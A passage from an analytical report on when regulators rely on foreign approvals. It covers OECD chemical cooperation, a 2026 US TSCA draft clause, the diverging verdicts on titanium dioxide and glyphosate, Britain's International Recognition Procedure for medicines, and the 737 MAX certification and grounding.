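OECD documents support much of their explanation. The 2004 comparison identified exposure assessment and national legislation as obstacles. Under the Parallel Process, governments routinely share only hazard assessments, and the 2006 description states that they "retain the sovereign right to make their own risk-based decisions". The 2005 deadline for a full system also passed with only a pilot in place.

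But the OECD had not formally given up the idea by 2012, when its summary still called the Parallel Process "a first step towards the mutual acceptance of new chemical notifications". Members may have dropped the idea later or just stopped working on it. The 2003 plan required a new risk assessment whenever uses or volumes differed, so acceptance would not have been automatic. Doa and Schweer are right that local conditions matter, but the expert group knew this and had tried to account for it in the plan.

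Their article gives a second explanation. Countries in the European Union left the OECD task force once the EU had set up REACH, its system for regulating chemicals, because REACH has no separate notification for new chemicals. Others, including Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States, continued. A single notification that gave access to all their markets would still have been useful, but much less so without the EU. The plan may therefore have failed partly because its members' procedures no longer matched, which is a different problem from disagreeing about risk.

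Work on common methods continued. One of the two parts of the OECD's *Decision-Recommendation on the Co-operative Investigation and Risk Reduction of Chemicals* (2018) focuses on harmonised methods for assessing hazard and exposure. Governments can use the same method to estimate exposure even though their rivers and factories differ.

### The US proposal of January 2026

The Republican proposal that Doa and Schweer oppose would go further than the Parallel Process. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company must notify the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it starts making a new industrial chemical, and the EPA then has 90 days to review the risks. In mid-January 2026, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released a draft bill that would change much of the act, the *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act*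 (2026). Its clause on foreign approvals is less than two pages long.

Under this clause, the EPA Administrator "may, upon application, exempt any person" from the notification and review requirements. The applicant must satisfy the Administrator that a competent authority in an OECD country has approved the chemical's manufacture, processing, distribution, use and disposal. The approval must be for the specific conditions of use named in the application.

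When considering the application, the Administrator "shall apply a rebuttable presumption" in favour of the foreign approval. The EPA would have to presume that the approved uses, with any restrictions the foreign regulator imposed, pose no unreasonable risk, including to groups who are especially exposed or vulnerable. The EPA could rebut this presumption with evidence to the contrary, but the clause does not specify how much evidence it would need.

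The word "may" leaves the EPA free to refuse, so the clause would not create a right to sell in the United States. IHMM's *TSCA Modernization Legislation* (2026), a memorandum from an American body that certifies hazardous-materials professionals, describes the clause as conditional reliance and "not necessarily an automatic pass-through". A summary in the hearing notice, which Hill Heat (2026) reproduces, says that companies could make the chemical in the United States but not import it, and would face the same restrictions as abroad. The clause itself is less explicit, mentioning those restrictions only as part of the presumption.

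The table compares what a receiving government would take from abroad under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Test data | Hazard assessment | Exposure and risk | Risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual Acceptance of Data | Foreign | Own | Own | Own |
| Parallel Process | Foreign | Foreign, unless it disagrees | Own | Own |
| 2003 plan, if uses and volume match | Foreign | Agreed jointly | Foreign | Foreign |
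| 2026 US draft, if uses match | Not specified | Foreign, by presumption | Foreign, by presumption | Own in law, with foreign approval presumed to meet it |

The US draft treats a foreign conclusion as evidence, which is a third option besides ignoring it or adopting it. American law would still forbid unreasonable risk, but a foreign finding that R₁(x) ≤ T₁ would count as a reason to believe that R₂(x) ≤ T₂ until someone showed otherwise.

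How well the clause would work depends on its conditions, which are looser in several ways than those in the OECD arrangements. The clause does not mention volume. If Australia had approved the invented dye at one tonne a year and an American company wanted to make a thousand, the presumption would apply unless the EPA treated volume as part of the conditions of use. Nor does the clause require the company to submit the foreign test data or assessment, although the EPA could probably insist on seeing them before it was satisfied. The clause could therefore allow a foreign conclusion to be accepted without the data behind it, whereas under MAD countries accept each other's data and draw their own conclusions.

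The clause would also accept approvals from any OECD member's regulator without anything like MAD's evaluations of national monitoring programmes. It has no rule for cases where the foreign regulator later withdraws its approval. It is also unclear what would count as an EU approval, since REACH has no separate notification for new chemicals.

### Delay and duplicated work

Supporters of the draft mainly complain about slow reviews. At a House hearing on 22 January, Kimberly Wise White of the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, testified that more than 80% of active reviews had passed the 90-day deadline and that 60% had been pending for over a year. She said 70% of the council's members had introduced new chemicals outside the United States because of the delays. She also said accepting foreign approvals would let the EPA concentrate on completely new chemistries,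 according to *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Legislation to Modernize TSCA* (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026).

John Carey of dsm-firmenich, a maker of fragrances and ingredients, told the same hearing that the EPA had received 593 notices of new chemicals in 2015 and only 154 in 2025. Nine of his company's notices had been waiting since 2020 or 2021. The fall in notices is what one would expect if slow reviews had driven companies abroad, but it doesn't prove that they did.

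There is little doubt that the delays are real. *The Foundation Is Set*, from the American Chemistry Council, reported 444 chemicals in the queue, about 92% of them past the deadline. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) put the backlog at 571 submissions on 1 June, down from 584 in January. The larger figure probably includes other kinds of submission, such as applications for low-volume exemptions.

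The more of these chemicals another OECD country has already approved for the same use, the more foreign approvals would shorten the queue. Supporters have not said how many there are. Many of the council's members have launched chemicals abroad, which suggests that the number isn't trivial, but some of those launches may have been in countries outside the OECD or for different uses.

At a Senate hearing in March, a speaker said that regulators in Europe and Asia demand less testing of the specialised chemicals used in advanced factories, and approve them in less than three months, because the factories use small quantities in controlled clean rooms (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, 2026). If that is correct, foreign approval would be most informative for this kind of chemical, because a clean room in Japan is probably much like one in Arizona. It would also mean that foreign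 regulators are faster partly because they require less data, so a country that saves time by accepting their approvals also accepts their lighter data requirements.

The US Chamber of Commerce supports the general idea, but its *Comments on Reforms to TSCA* (2026) asks that approvals from US agencies for the same use receive at least as much weight as foreign ones. The EPA sometimes approves a chemical under another law, such as the Clean Air Act, and then reviews it again under TSCA. As drafted, the presumption would apply to an approval from another OECD country but not to one from a different EPA office.

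### The case against the draft

Doa and Schweer argue that a foreign regulator has not studied American exposure. In the United States, workers may handle the chemical differently, factories may release more of it, and people may live closer to the factories. In 2016 Congress required the EPA to judge new chemicals under their conditions of use, and Doa and Schweer see relying on foreign approvals as a retreat from that requirement.

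Their argument is strongest against automatic acceptance, which the draft does not propose. An application would have to match the foreign approval's conditions of use, and the EPA could reject it. But the presumption would change who has to produce evidence. At present the EPA has to reach its own finding on each new chemical. Under the draft, officials who suspected that American exposure was higher would need enough evidence to rebut the presumption, and confidentiality rules might keep them from seeing all the information the foreign regulator had.

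Tracey Woodruff, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, raised a related objection at the January hearing to other parts of the draft, which would limit the EPA's review to uses that the company identifies. Current law covers all reasonably foreseen uses, and companies find new uses for a chemical once it is on the market. Woodruff also disputed that the EPA blocks innovation, pointing out that it had approved the overwhelming majority of new chemicals submitted since 2016.

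Wise White, by contrast, complained that the EPA had found an unreasonable risk in every new chemical it reviewed. That is an exaggeration. Beveridge & Diamond counted 13 findings of "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" in the first half of 2026. In all the other reviews completed in that period, the EPA found that the chemical or new use "may present" such a risk. A "may present" finding leads to an order that can set conditions on the chemical, so the EPA can find a possible risk in nearly every chemical and still allow most of them onto the market.

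Because of this practice, exempting a chemical from review under the proposal would often mean replacing the EPA's conditions with those of a foreign regulator. If the foreign conditions were equally strict, companies would save time and the public would lose nothing. If the foreign regulator had imposed none, the United States would be accepting a higher level of risk, or at least a lower level of caution, without Congress having chosen that level.

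### Where the proposal stands

The draft is unlikely to become law soon. Senate Republicans released their own draft, which focuses on the review of new chemicals, on 26 February, according to Wiley Rein's *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026). By late June nobody had formally introduced either draft, and Democrats had responded coldly to both.

The EPA's authority to collect fees from chemical companies was due to expire on 30 September, so Congress needed to pass a bill to renew it, and Republicans had hoped to attach other amendments to that bill. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that Congress instead extended the authority until 11 December in a temporary spending law and put off the other amendments as the midterm elections approached.

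Democrats then won both chambers. *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026) says the outgoing Congress could still renew the fees but will probably leave the substance of the act alone. Some leading Democrats agree that reviews take too long. At the January hearing, Paul Tonko, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, supported renewing the fees, publishing more about the status of reviews and letting companies consult the EPA earlier. All three measures would speed up the EPA's own assessments without having it rely on anyone else's.

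## Titanium dioxide and glyphosate: different verdicts from overlapping evidence

Governments that share chemical data can still interpret them independently, and sometimes they reach opposite conclusions. The European Union banned titanium dioxide, a white pigment, from food in 2022, while authorities in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Great Britain reviewed much of the same evidence and continued to allow it. The disagreement over glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, is more famous but less useful as an example here, because the bodies that disagreed had different evidence and partly answered different questions.

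Regulators can reach different verdicts because they choose different studies, interpret the same study differently, ask different questions, or set different burdens of proof. The burden of proof determines who has to show what before a product whose safety is in doubt can stay on the market.

### Europe changes its mind about a white pigment

Food companies use titanium dioxide, labelled E171 in Europe, to whiten chewing gum, cake icing and sauces. It works because its particles are large enough to scatter light. Food-grade powder also contains some nanoparticles, which are smaller than 100 nanometres, colourless and too small to whiten food. These may behave differently in the body from larger particles.

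In 2021 a panel of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, decided that the food additive titanium dioxide (E171) "can no longer be considered as safe". *Safety assessment of titanium dioxide (E171) as a food additive* (Younes, Aquilina and colleagues, 2021) concluded that titanium dioxide particles can break DNA strands and damage chromosomes, but not cause gene mutations. The panel could not tell which particle sizes or shapes were responsible, or whether there was a dose below which no damage occurs, so it could not rule out that E171 was genotoxic (damaging to DNA).

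EFSA had found no such concern in 2016, and it kept that view after examining four newer studies in 2018 and a French review in 2019. It later changed its view partly because of new evidence and partly because of new rules about which evidence to count. In 2018 EFSA had broadened its nanotechnology guidance to cover materials that contain some nanoparticles but weren't designed to. E171 is such a material, so the panel now had to consider tests that used only nanoparticles.

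The European Commission then removed the authorisation, and the use of E171 in food has been banned in the EU since 7 August 2022. According to the regulation on EUR-Lex, EFSA had neither identified nor recommended any new study that could settle whether E171 damages DNA.

EU authorities have treated titanium dioxide differently across products. The European Medicines Agency considers its risk in medicines negligible, according to Precheza's *The European Food Safety Authority accepts that the risks from titanium dioxide* (2025). Precheza makes the pigment, and its headline attributes this conclusion to EFSA, although by the company's own account the medicines agency reached it.

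In a separate case, an EU court annulled the classification of titanium dioxide powder as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. Ingredients Network reported that some commentators wondered whether E171 would return to food. The food ban stayed in place because the case concerned only inhalation.

### The later reviews and the studies they counted

Four later reviews all concluded that E171 in food was not a health concern, or was unlikely to be one. Health Canada and Food Standards Australia New Zealand (FSANZ) published theirs in 2022. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which advises governments worldwide, met in late 2023. Britain's Committee on Toxicity (COT) and Committee on Mutagenicity (COM) finished theirs in 2024.

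Every reviewer left out some studies or gave them less weight. EFSA's panel considered tests on particles under 30 nanometres to be of limited relevance because these make up about 1% of E171 or less, but it did count tests on larger nanoparticles. FSANZ's *Titanium Dioxide as a Food Additive* (2022) was much more restrictive, concentrating on studies in which animals ate food-grade pigment mixed into their diet and treating most others as supporting evidence.

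FSANZ objected to the others mainly because of clumping. The particles stick together in food, but in many experiments researchers break up the clumps with ultrasound and give animals the pigment in water, which exposes them to more free nanoparticles than people get from food. The ultrasound can also create reactive chemicals that might affect the result. Health Canada's *Titanium dioxide (TiO2) as a food additive* also puts most emphasis on feeding studies, and adds that proteins in food bind to the particles and may make them less toxic.

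These are reasonable grounds for giving the studies less weight. But whether clumps break apart in the gut is an empirical question. EFSA's panel thought conditions there might affect the number of free particles. FSANZ found no evidence that clumps break apart, and cited an experiment in which large clumps formed in simulated digestive fluids.

### The same animal studies, read differently

EFSA, Health Canada, FSANZ and COT all discussed the same handful of animal studies. In one of them, Bettini and colleagues (2017) gave rats water containing E171 dispersed with ultrasound. After 100 days, four of the 11 treated rats and none of the untreated rats had developed small clusters of abnormal glands in the colon, which sometimes precede cancer. Blevins and colleagues (2019) then mixed E171 into rats' food, at up to 27 times the dose, and saw no increase in these clusters.

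EFSA's panel accepted that nobody had replicated the first result. But it criticised the second study's methods and was unsure how many free nanoparticles the rats had absorbed from their food, so it concluded that E171 may cause the clusters if dispersed beforehand. FSANZ knew that much of the colon surface in the second study was hard to see under the microscope. But it pointed out that the researchers had still detected more clusters in rats given a known carcinogen, so their method could probably have found an effect. COT's *Statement on the safety of Titanium Dioxide (E171) as a Food Additive* (2024) notes that untreated rats in other studies developed clusters too.

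A large reproductive study, which industry commissioned after EFSA asked for one in 2016, caused less disagreement. Rats ate up to 1,000 milligrams of E171 per kilogram of body weight a day, across generations, and all the reviewers accepted that it had not harmed their fertility or their young. EFSA's panel found shortcomings in the design of the study's immune test and said it could not reach a conclusion from it. FSANZ considered the test invalid because the laboratory had not treated the comparison group at the same time, but still reported "no evidence of developmental immunotoxicity". Both statements are true because EFSA was asking whether the study had shown safety, while FSANZ was asking whether it had shown harm.

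For FSANZ, extra data did settle a question about an old American cancer study. In 1979 the US National Cancer Institute reported that titanium dioxide did not cause cancer in rats and mice that ate it for two years, at up to 5% of their diet. EFSA relied on this study in 2016. By 2021 there were doubts about whether the pigment tested, Unitane 0-220, resembled modern E171. The study gave no particle sizes, and the manufacturer and factory no longer existed. However, two companies still had samples, and an unpublished industry analysis found that 20% to 44% of the particles were nanoparticles, much as in E171 today. EFSA's panel had not received this analysis, but FSANZ did in 2022 and accepted the study as suitable.

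FSANZ and Health Canada also had data that were not available to EFSA, so titanium dioxide is an imperfect test of how regulators judge the same evidence. But new data can't explain all of the disagreement. In Britain, COT and COM disagreed with EFSA after an initial review of its opinion, before they began their own full assessment. COT published that view in January 2022.

### What to do about a possible risk to DNA

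The reviewers most needed a study that fed food-grade pigment to animals in their diet and then checked for DNA damage, but FSANZ acknowledged that nobody had done one. In the animal studies FSANZ did have, researchers gave the pigment by stomach tube or injection and found no DNA damage. New laboratory tests on cells were also negative, but in one of them the particles never entered the cells, which makes that result less reassuring.

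COM (2024) regraded the studies EFSA had cited and graded newer ones. Only two of the animal studies met its highest standard, and both were negative. Four of nine weaker studies were positive, but all nine used nanoparticles rather than E171, and only two gave them by mouth. COM concluded that there was little evidence of a health concern, but wrote that a definitive assessment was difficult without high-quality tests on E171 itself.

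According to COT, JECFA too acknowledged uncertainties in the genotoxicity data. JECFA gave more weight to the pigment's very low absorption and to the long-term feeding studies, in which animals did not develop cancer. Quality Assurance Magazine reports that JECFA did not find the evidence of genotoxicity convincing.

| Reviewer | View of DNA damage | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2021 | Concern not ruled out | No longer considered safe |
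| Health Canada, 2022 | No damage in animals, but few studies | No conclusive evidence of a concern |
| FSANZ, 2022 | No evidence of damage, but no feeding studies | No evidence of a concern |
| JECFA, 2023 | No convincing evidence, some uncertainty | No numerical limit needed |
| COT and COM, 2024 | Little evidence, definitive assessment difficult | Risk to health unlikely |

The reviewers disagreed less about the science than their conclusions suggest. Health Canada points out that EFSA's panel concluded only that E171 might damage DNA. Health Canada recommended more research but decided, in a passage that COT quotes, that the gaps in the evidence were too small to "warrant a more precautionary approach". So EFSA treated the lack of good studies as a reason to withdraw approval, while the other reviewers wanted more studies done with the product still on sale.

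Two regulators could agree on the science and still reach different verdicts. If both thought there was a 3% chance that E171 damages DNA at the doses people eat, a regulator that needs to be 99% sure of safety would ban it, and one that needs good evidence of harm would allow it.

EFSA also had a technical reason for not setting a safe dose. COT took the highest dose in the reproductive study, 1,000 milligrams per kilogram a day, and divided it by 100 to allow for differences between rats and people and among people, which gave a safe daily intake of 10 milligrams per kilogram. This calculation assumes that some dose does no harm. If a single particle could damage DNA, there might be no such dose, and EFSA's panel did not know whether there was one. It therefore could not estimate R, the size of the risk, well enough to compare it with T, the risk tolerance, so the outcome depended on the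 burden of proof.

Regulators who agree that a product is safe can still disagree about how much of it is safe. JECFA set no numerical limit for E171, whereas COT set one and estimated that the young people in Britain who eat the most E171 could take in up to 2.6 times that amount. COT still considered harm unlikely, because it had assumed that every food in the relevant categories contained the maximum level of the pigment, and because even the highest dose in the rat study had done no damage. A country that adopted COT's limit without this explanation might start an unnecessary recall.

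The four later reviews are not four independent judgments against EFSA. COT members commented on Health Canada's report before publication. JECFA's *Evaluation of certain food additives* lists a FSANZ scientist and three people from Health Canada among its participants. It also lists Diane Benford and Maria Jose Frutos Fernández, who are both named as authors on EFSA's opinion. The report doesn't record each participant's views, so there is no way to tell whether these two changed their minds or applied different rules to the same doubts.

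### Glyphosate: different evidence and different questions

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Later that year EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. In 2016 the US EPA found that it was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" at the doses relevant to its risk assessment.

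A common explanation, that IARC assesses hazard and regulators assess risk, accounts for part of the gap between IARC and the EPA on glyphosate. A chemical could be carcinogenic in large amounts and harmless as a trace on bread, so both could be right. The explanation accounts for less of the gap between IARC and EFSA, because EFSA considered the hazard as well as the risk and disagreed with IARC about the hazard too.

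The EPA and IARC also relied on different studies. *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (Benbrook, 2019) compared the genotoxicity tests they used. The EPA considered only 51 of the 118 tests in the main tables of IARC's report. It relied mostly on unpublished tests commissioned by manufacturers, while IARC relied mostly on published research. Only one of 95 company tests was positive, compared with 84 of 117 published ones.

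The two groups of researchers were often looking for different things, which makes that contrast less damning than it looks. More than half of the company tests checked for mutations in bacteria, while academic researchers ran nearly all the tests that looked for direct DNA damage from pure glyphosate. Benbrook counts a test as positive if the researchers reported a statistically significant effect at one or more doses and IARC or the EPA agreed, so an effect at a single dose counts as much as an effect at every dose. Companies have an interest in negative results, and journals may be more likely to publish positive ones.

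The substance tested also matters. Farmers spray a mixture of glyphosate and other ingredients, some of which help it get into plants. The EPA concentrated on pure glyphosate, whereas IARC gave a lot of weight to tests of the mixtures. IARC also put considerable weight on three positive studies of people exposed to the mixtures, while the EPA gave them little or none. Benbrook, a consultant, argues that regulators should assess the mixtures because nobody uses glyphosate alone. The EPA was also mainly concerned with residues in food, but IARC included farm workers, who can absorb far more through the skin from a backpack sprayer or a leaking hose.

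IARC and EFSA interpreted some of the same studies differently. In two studies of male mice, certain tumours became more frequent as the dose rose, but no treated group had significantly more of them than the untreated group. IARC counted the upward trends as evidence that glyphosate can cause cancer. EFSA gave more weight to the comparisons between groups and to the inconsistency across studies. Trend tests are better than group comparisons at detecting increases in rare tumours, but scientists who look at enough tumour types in enough studies will find some upward trends by chance.

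EFSA also used five long-term animal studies that IARC did not have. Those studies were unpublished, and IARC accepts only public evidence that is detailed enough for outside scientists to check. Under the OECD's chemicals agreement, governments instead establish trust in studies by inspecting laboratories. A confidential company study can therefore qualify for acceptance by every participating government even though IARC cannot use it.

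Glyphosate is therefore fairly weak evidence that identical data lead to different verdicts. A government choosing whether to trust IARC or the EPA would first have to decide whether it was worried about consumers or farm workers.

### Which disagreements shared data can remove

Sharing data can remove disagreements over the choice of studies when one side lacks a study. If IARC had been able to use EFSA's five extra animal studies, both agencies would have been assessing the same animal data. They might still have disagreed, because some of those studies also showed upward trends in tumours, which EFSA discounted. Sharing doesn't resolve disagreements over studies that both sides have but only one considers relevant. FSANZ had access to ten published cell studies of food-grade or similar pigment, some of them positive, but set them aside because Health Canada had found that none followed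 OECD guidelines and most had serious flaws.

The more detailed the shared data, the more it helps other regulators interpret a study. A summary table of tumours in mice is enough for them to dispute the results, but data for each animal lets them redo the statistics. The old samples of Unitane 0-220 were more useful than either, because chemists could measure what the original researchers had left out. An AI evaluator that keeps its full logs and the exact version of the model gives foreign officials a similar chance to check things nobody thought to report. Even when the facts are clear, regulators can disagree about which statistical test matters more.

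Differences in the question asked are easier to deal with, although more data won't remove them. A receiving government can check what the foreign regulator was asked, about which product and which people, and decide whether it needs the same question answered. An assessment of glyphosate on food doesn't cover backpack spraying, however good the test data are.

Regulators with the same data can still disagree about the burden of proof, but new data might resolve the disagreement. FSANZ and COM both said they wanted high-quality genotoxicity studies of food-grade pigment. EFSA has not said that it would be satisfied if those studies found no damage, though such a result would make the other reviewers more confident. Two regulators could agree before a test is run which result would change each of their conclusions.

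## Medicines and aircraft: where foreign approvals carry weight

The regulators who disagreed about titanium dioxide had no duty to consider each other's conclusions. In medicines and aircraft, some regulators have agreed in advance to start from a foreign approval, and for simple changes to an aircraft they accept it without doing their own technical check. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that relying on a foreign regulator's conclusions can go very badly.

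### Britain's recognition of foreign medicine approvals

Since 1 January 2024, companies have been able to use the International Recognition Procedure to ask Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, to approve a medicine already approved abroad. The foreign approval must come from a regulator in Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States or the European Union (with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The MHRA revised its guidance in July 2026 but kept the same seven jurisdictions, according to the change log in *International Recognition Procedure* (2026).

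RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that in 2023 Jeremy Hunt, then the finance minister, promised "rapid, often near automatic sign-off" for products approved elsewhere. The system the MHRA built is more cautious.

Suppose Japan has approved a company's new migraine tablet. The MHRA's guidance for applicants, *International Recognition Procedure*, requires the company to send the technical file that Japanese officials reviewed, including its answers to their questions. The company must also send the approval letter, unredacted English translations of every version of the Japanese assessment reports, and a list of differences between the Japanese and British files. If any other regulator on the MHRA's list has refused the tablet, the company must report the refusal and the reasons for it. The MHRA therefore learns about foreign officials' doubts as well as their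 decision, and a company can't pick the most lenient of the seven jurisdictions without disclosing refusals by the others.

The Japanese review must also have been full and independent. If Japan had approved the tablet by relying on the United States, the company could not use the Japanese approval. Without this rule, country after country could approve a medicine based on a single review that no other regulator had read. Emergency approvals don't qualify either.

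There are two routes with different time limits, counted from the day the MHRA confirms that the application is complete.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the foreign approval | Up to 2 years | Up to 10 years, or more in exceptional cases |
| Time limit | 60 days | 110 days |
| Pause for the company to answer questions | None | One, at day 70, for up to 60 days |
| If major objections remain | May move to Route B | Expert advice, then the 210-day national timetable |

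Any one of 23 features puts an application on Route B. Some are gaps in the foreign review, such as a factory that the foreign regulator did not assess. Others make the evidence harder to judge, such as a main trial with no comparison group or a medicine that works differently from any earlier one. An application also takes this longer route if the foreign regulator relied on a guideline that the MHRA has not adopted, or if the medicine needs special safety measures in Britain. If the migraine tablet is the first of its kind, it will go on Route B however thorough the Japanese review was.

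### What the MHRA still decides

On both routes the MHRA makes a "targeted assessment" rather than a full one, and it can reject the application if it finds the evidence not robust enough. British law determines whether the product counts as a medicine. The MHRA also applies its own requirements on factory certificates, studies in children and plans for managing risks. The company may reword the approved use to fit British clinical practice but can't widen it.

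After approval, companies can use later foreign decisions to support changes to a British licence. But if the foreign regulator concludes during a renewal that the benefits no longer outweigh the risks, the company must tell the MHRA without delay. The American draft bill on foreign chemical approvals lacks this safeguard.

In the earlier notation, the tablet gets a shorter British review if a foreign regulator has found that R₁(x) ≤ T₁. If the MHRA finds a serious problem during that review that the company can't resolve, it goes back to asking whether R₂(x) ≤ T₂. It can do this fairly easily because it has had x, the full data, from the start.

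### Use and speed

Companies have used the procedure often. The MHRA had decided 456 applications by 1 May 2025, according to figures that Wang, Zhang and Uddin obtained through a freedom-of-information request for *A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure*. These included 25 new active substances, 11 on Route A and 14 on Route B. Of the Route B substances, 11 had approval from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), two from the United States and one from Canada. The three approved in North America reached Britain before the EU had approved them.

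The new substances on Route B took 184 days on average, well over the 110-day limit and longer than the 170 days allowed with the longest permitted pause. Some applications may have fallen back on the national timetable, or the researchers may have started counting earlier than the MHRA does. The MHRA's recent figures look better. It decided 96% of recognition applications on time between April and September 2026 (MHRA, 2026), and the September medians were 60 days for Route A and 109 for Route B. Both medians are almost exactly at their limits, so the MHRA seems to use nearly all the time it has.

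The savings are clearest for established medicines, which took a median of 200 days on the national route that month. For new active substances, the national median was 86 days, shorter than the median for Route B. The comparison is rough because one month covers few new medicines and Route B also handles other products. Still, it suggests that a well-staffed regulator may not save much time by relying on a foreign review of a new active substance.

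It is harder to judge how much the British check adds, because neither Wang and colleagues' paper nor the MHRA's performance figures include the number of refusals. Very few refusals could mean that the check is a formality, or that companies send only their strongest applications.

The MHRA wants at least half of its evaluations of innovative medicines to go through the national route rather than through reliance on other regulators, according to Citeline's *UK MHRA*, a trade press article. That would presumably keep its own assessors in practice. It also helps other countries, since regulators can rely on foreign approvals only if some of them do full reviews.

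### How Europe validates an American aircraft

A type certificate is the legal approval of an aircraft's design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of a Boeing, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then decides whether to validate that certificate for Europe. The two authorities swap roles for an Airbus.

A 2008 agreement between the United States and the European Union governs this. The detailed rules are in FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, whose current version took effect in amended form in June 2025, according to FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. Each authority must give the other's certification the same validity as if it had made it itself. How much the importing authority may check depends on what it is importing:

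- For most repairs and many replacement parts, it accepts the foreign approval automatically, without an application.
- For simple design changes that need a new certificate, it makes no technical check. It must issue the certificate within 15 working days.
- For new airliner types, and for changes that involve new technology or a topic on its published list of concerns, it may examine the design itself.

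Even in the last case, the importing authority's staff write a work plan limited to the features that triggered the closer look. They must justify each test report they want to read and get their managers' approval. If the importing authority thinks the other side has wrongly classified a change as simple, it must still process the change as simple and raise the matter in a later audit.

For everything outside the work plan, the FAA checks the design against European rules on EASA's behalf. The EU keeps its own standard but relies on the FAA's judgment of whether the aircraft meets it. This is roughly the case where a government approves when R₁(x) ≤ T₂. The EU is accepting more than test data, because American engineers also interpret the data.

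### What Europe did not know about the 737 MAX

Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA in June 2012 to certify the 737 MAX, the fourth generation of an airliner from the 1960s. The two authorities followed an earlier version of the EU-US procedures. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes how its team concentrated on the main new features it had heard about, including the larger engines, the electronically controlled wing spoilers and the new cockpit displays. In March 2017 the FAA certified the first model and EASA validated it.

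The aircraft also had a new software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had added it to meet handling rules that apply when an aircraft is close to stalling. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. According to EASA, nobody had adequately pointed out to the agency that MCAS was new or critical.

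The FAA did not understand MCAS well either. After the crashes, it asked a panel of experts from American agencies and nine foreign authorities to review the certification. The panel found that the FAA did not know enough about how MCAS worked and had only a limited role in overseeing it (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The documents submitted to the FAA never evaluated MCAS as a complete function (Shepardson and Freed, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, 2019). Boeing had also rated an unintended activation as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", which allowed it to do a less rigorous analysis.

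EASA was therefore relying on the FAA, which was relying on Boeing. A rule like the MHRA's ban on second-hand approvals would not have prevented this, because the greatest weakness was the FAA's reliance on a company it regulated.

### Two crashes and separate groundings

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive with instructions for pilots whose aircraft repeatedly pushed its nose down. EASA endorsed the directive and published it the same day, so Europe was still following the FAA's judgment after the first crash.

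An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board. This time other governments acted before the FAA did. China told its airlines to stop flying the aircraft on 11 March, the day the FAA announced that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS. EASA suspended flights on 12 March, including flights into Europe by foreign airlines, because technical evidence pointed to similar causes in the two accidents. Canada and the United States followed on 13 March.

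Although EASA had validated the certificate in 2017, it could stop trusting the aircraft once new evidence arrived, and it did not need the FAA's agreement to act. EASA had had no official role in the Lion Air investigation, but Ethiopia asked it to help read and analyse the flight recorders, which gave it its own source of information.

### Europe's own review

In September 2019 EASA's head, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agency would not delegate the decision to let the 737 MAX fly again, according to City AM's *Boeing 737 Max*. EASA also required its own broader design review, a sufficient understanding of both crashes, and better pilot training. Around 20 of its experts had worked on the aircraft for about 20 months when it proposed its conditions (EASA, 2020).

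EASA found problems well beyond MCAS. A failure in one bundle of wires could have moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, without a command. Pilots in a simulator had too much to do when they followed the original procedure for unreliable airspeed readings. In some simulated failures, EASA's pilots got different results from those in Boeing's documents. EASA concluded that the weaknesses in how Boeing had developed MCAS were not isolated.

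EASA's review of the 737 Max was independent in that the agency chose what to examine and drew its own conclusions, but it was not completely separate from other regulators' work. Business Traveler USA's *Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe’s Skies* reported that EASA said it had run its own flight tests and simulator sessions and "did not rely on others". For one type of failure, though, it relied partly on tests by other authorities because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator. It also worked with the FAA, Canada and Brazil throughout.

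### Different dates and conditions for flying again

The FAA published its approval for the Boeing 737 MAX to return to service on 20 November 2020. EASA lifted its ban about ten weeks later, on 27 January 2021. Mining Weekly's *Boeing 737 MAX cleared to return to service by European aviation regulators* reports that Britain lifted its ban the same day, after its aviation authority used detailed information from EASA and the FAA.

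EASA required the same physical changes as the FAA, so American and European aircraft would have no technical or software differences (Engineering News, 2021). But EASA set its own limits in the European flight manual. It prohibited a type of high-precision approach to airports, because Boeing had not tested suitable sensor failures during such approaches and EASA's own simulator tests had not fully satisfied the agency. EASA also raised the minimum height for using the autopilot, assuming that pilots would need a full second to notice a problem instead of the half-second in the original validation.

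The ban on these approaches and the training requirement also applied to foreign airlines flying to Europe, under a directive that EASA (2021) later extended to another version of the MAX. Authorities can therefore accept the same repaired aircraft but set different rules for flying it.

### What makes reliance possible

Reliance is easiest where the two regulators apply similar rules. In Citeline's *UK's International Recognition Procedure*, the head of the MHRA's procedure said that companies with an EMA approval could expect a British one within 60 days because the EU's requirements are similar to Britain's, while others might wait longer. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in *Aircraft Certification* (2022) that American and European certification were also largely similar. It attributed this to the 2008 agreement, so cooperation can produce similar rules as well as depend on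 them.

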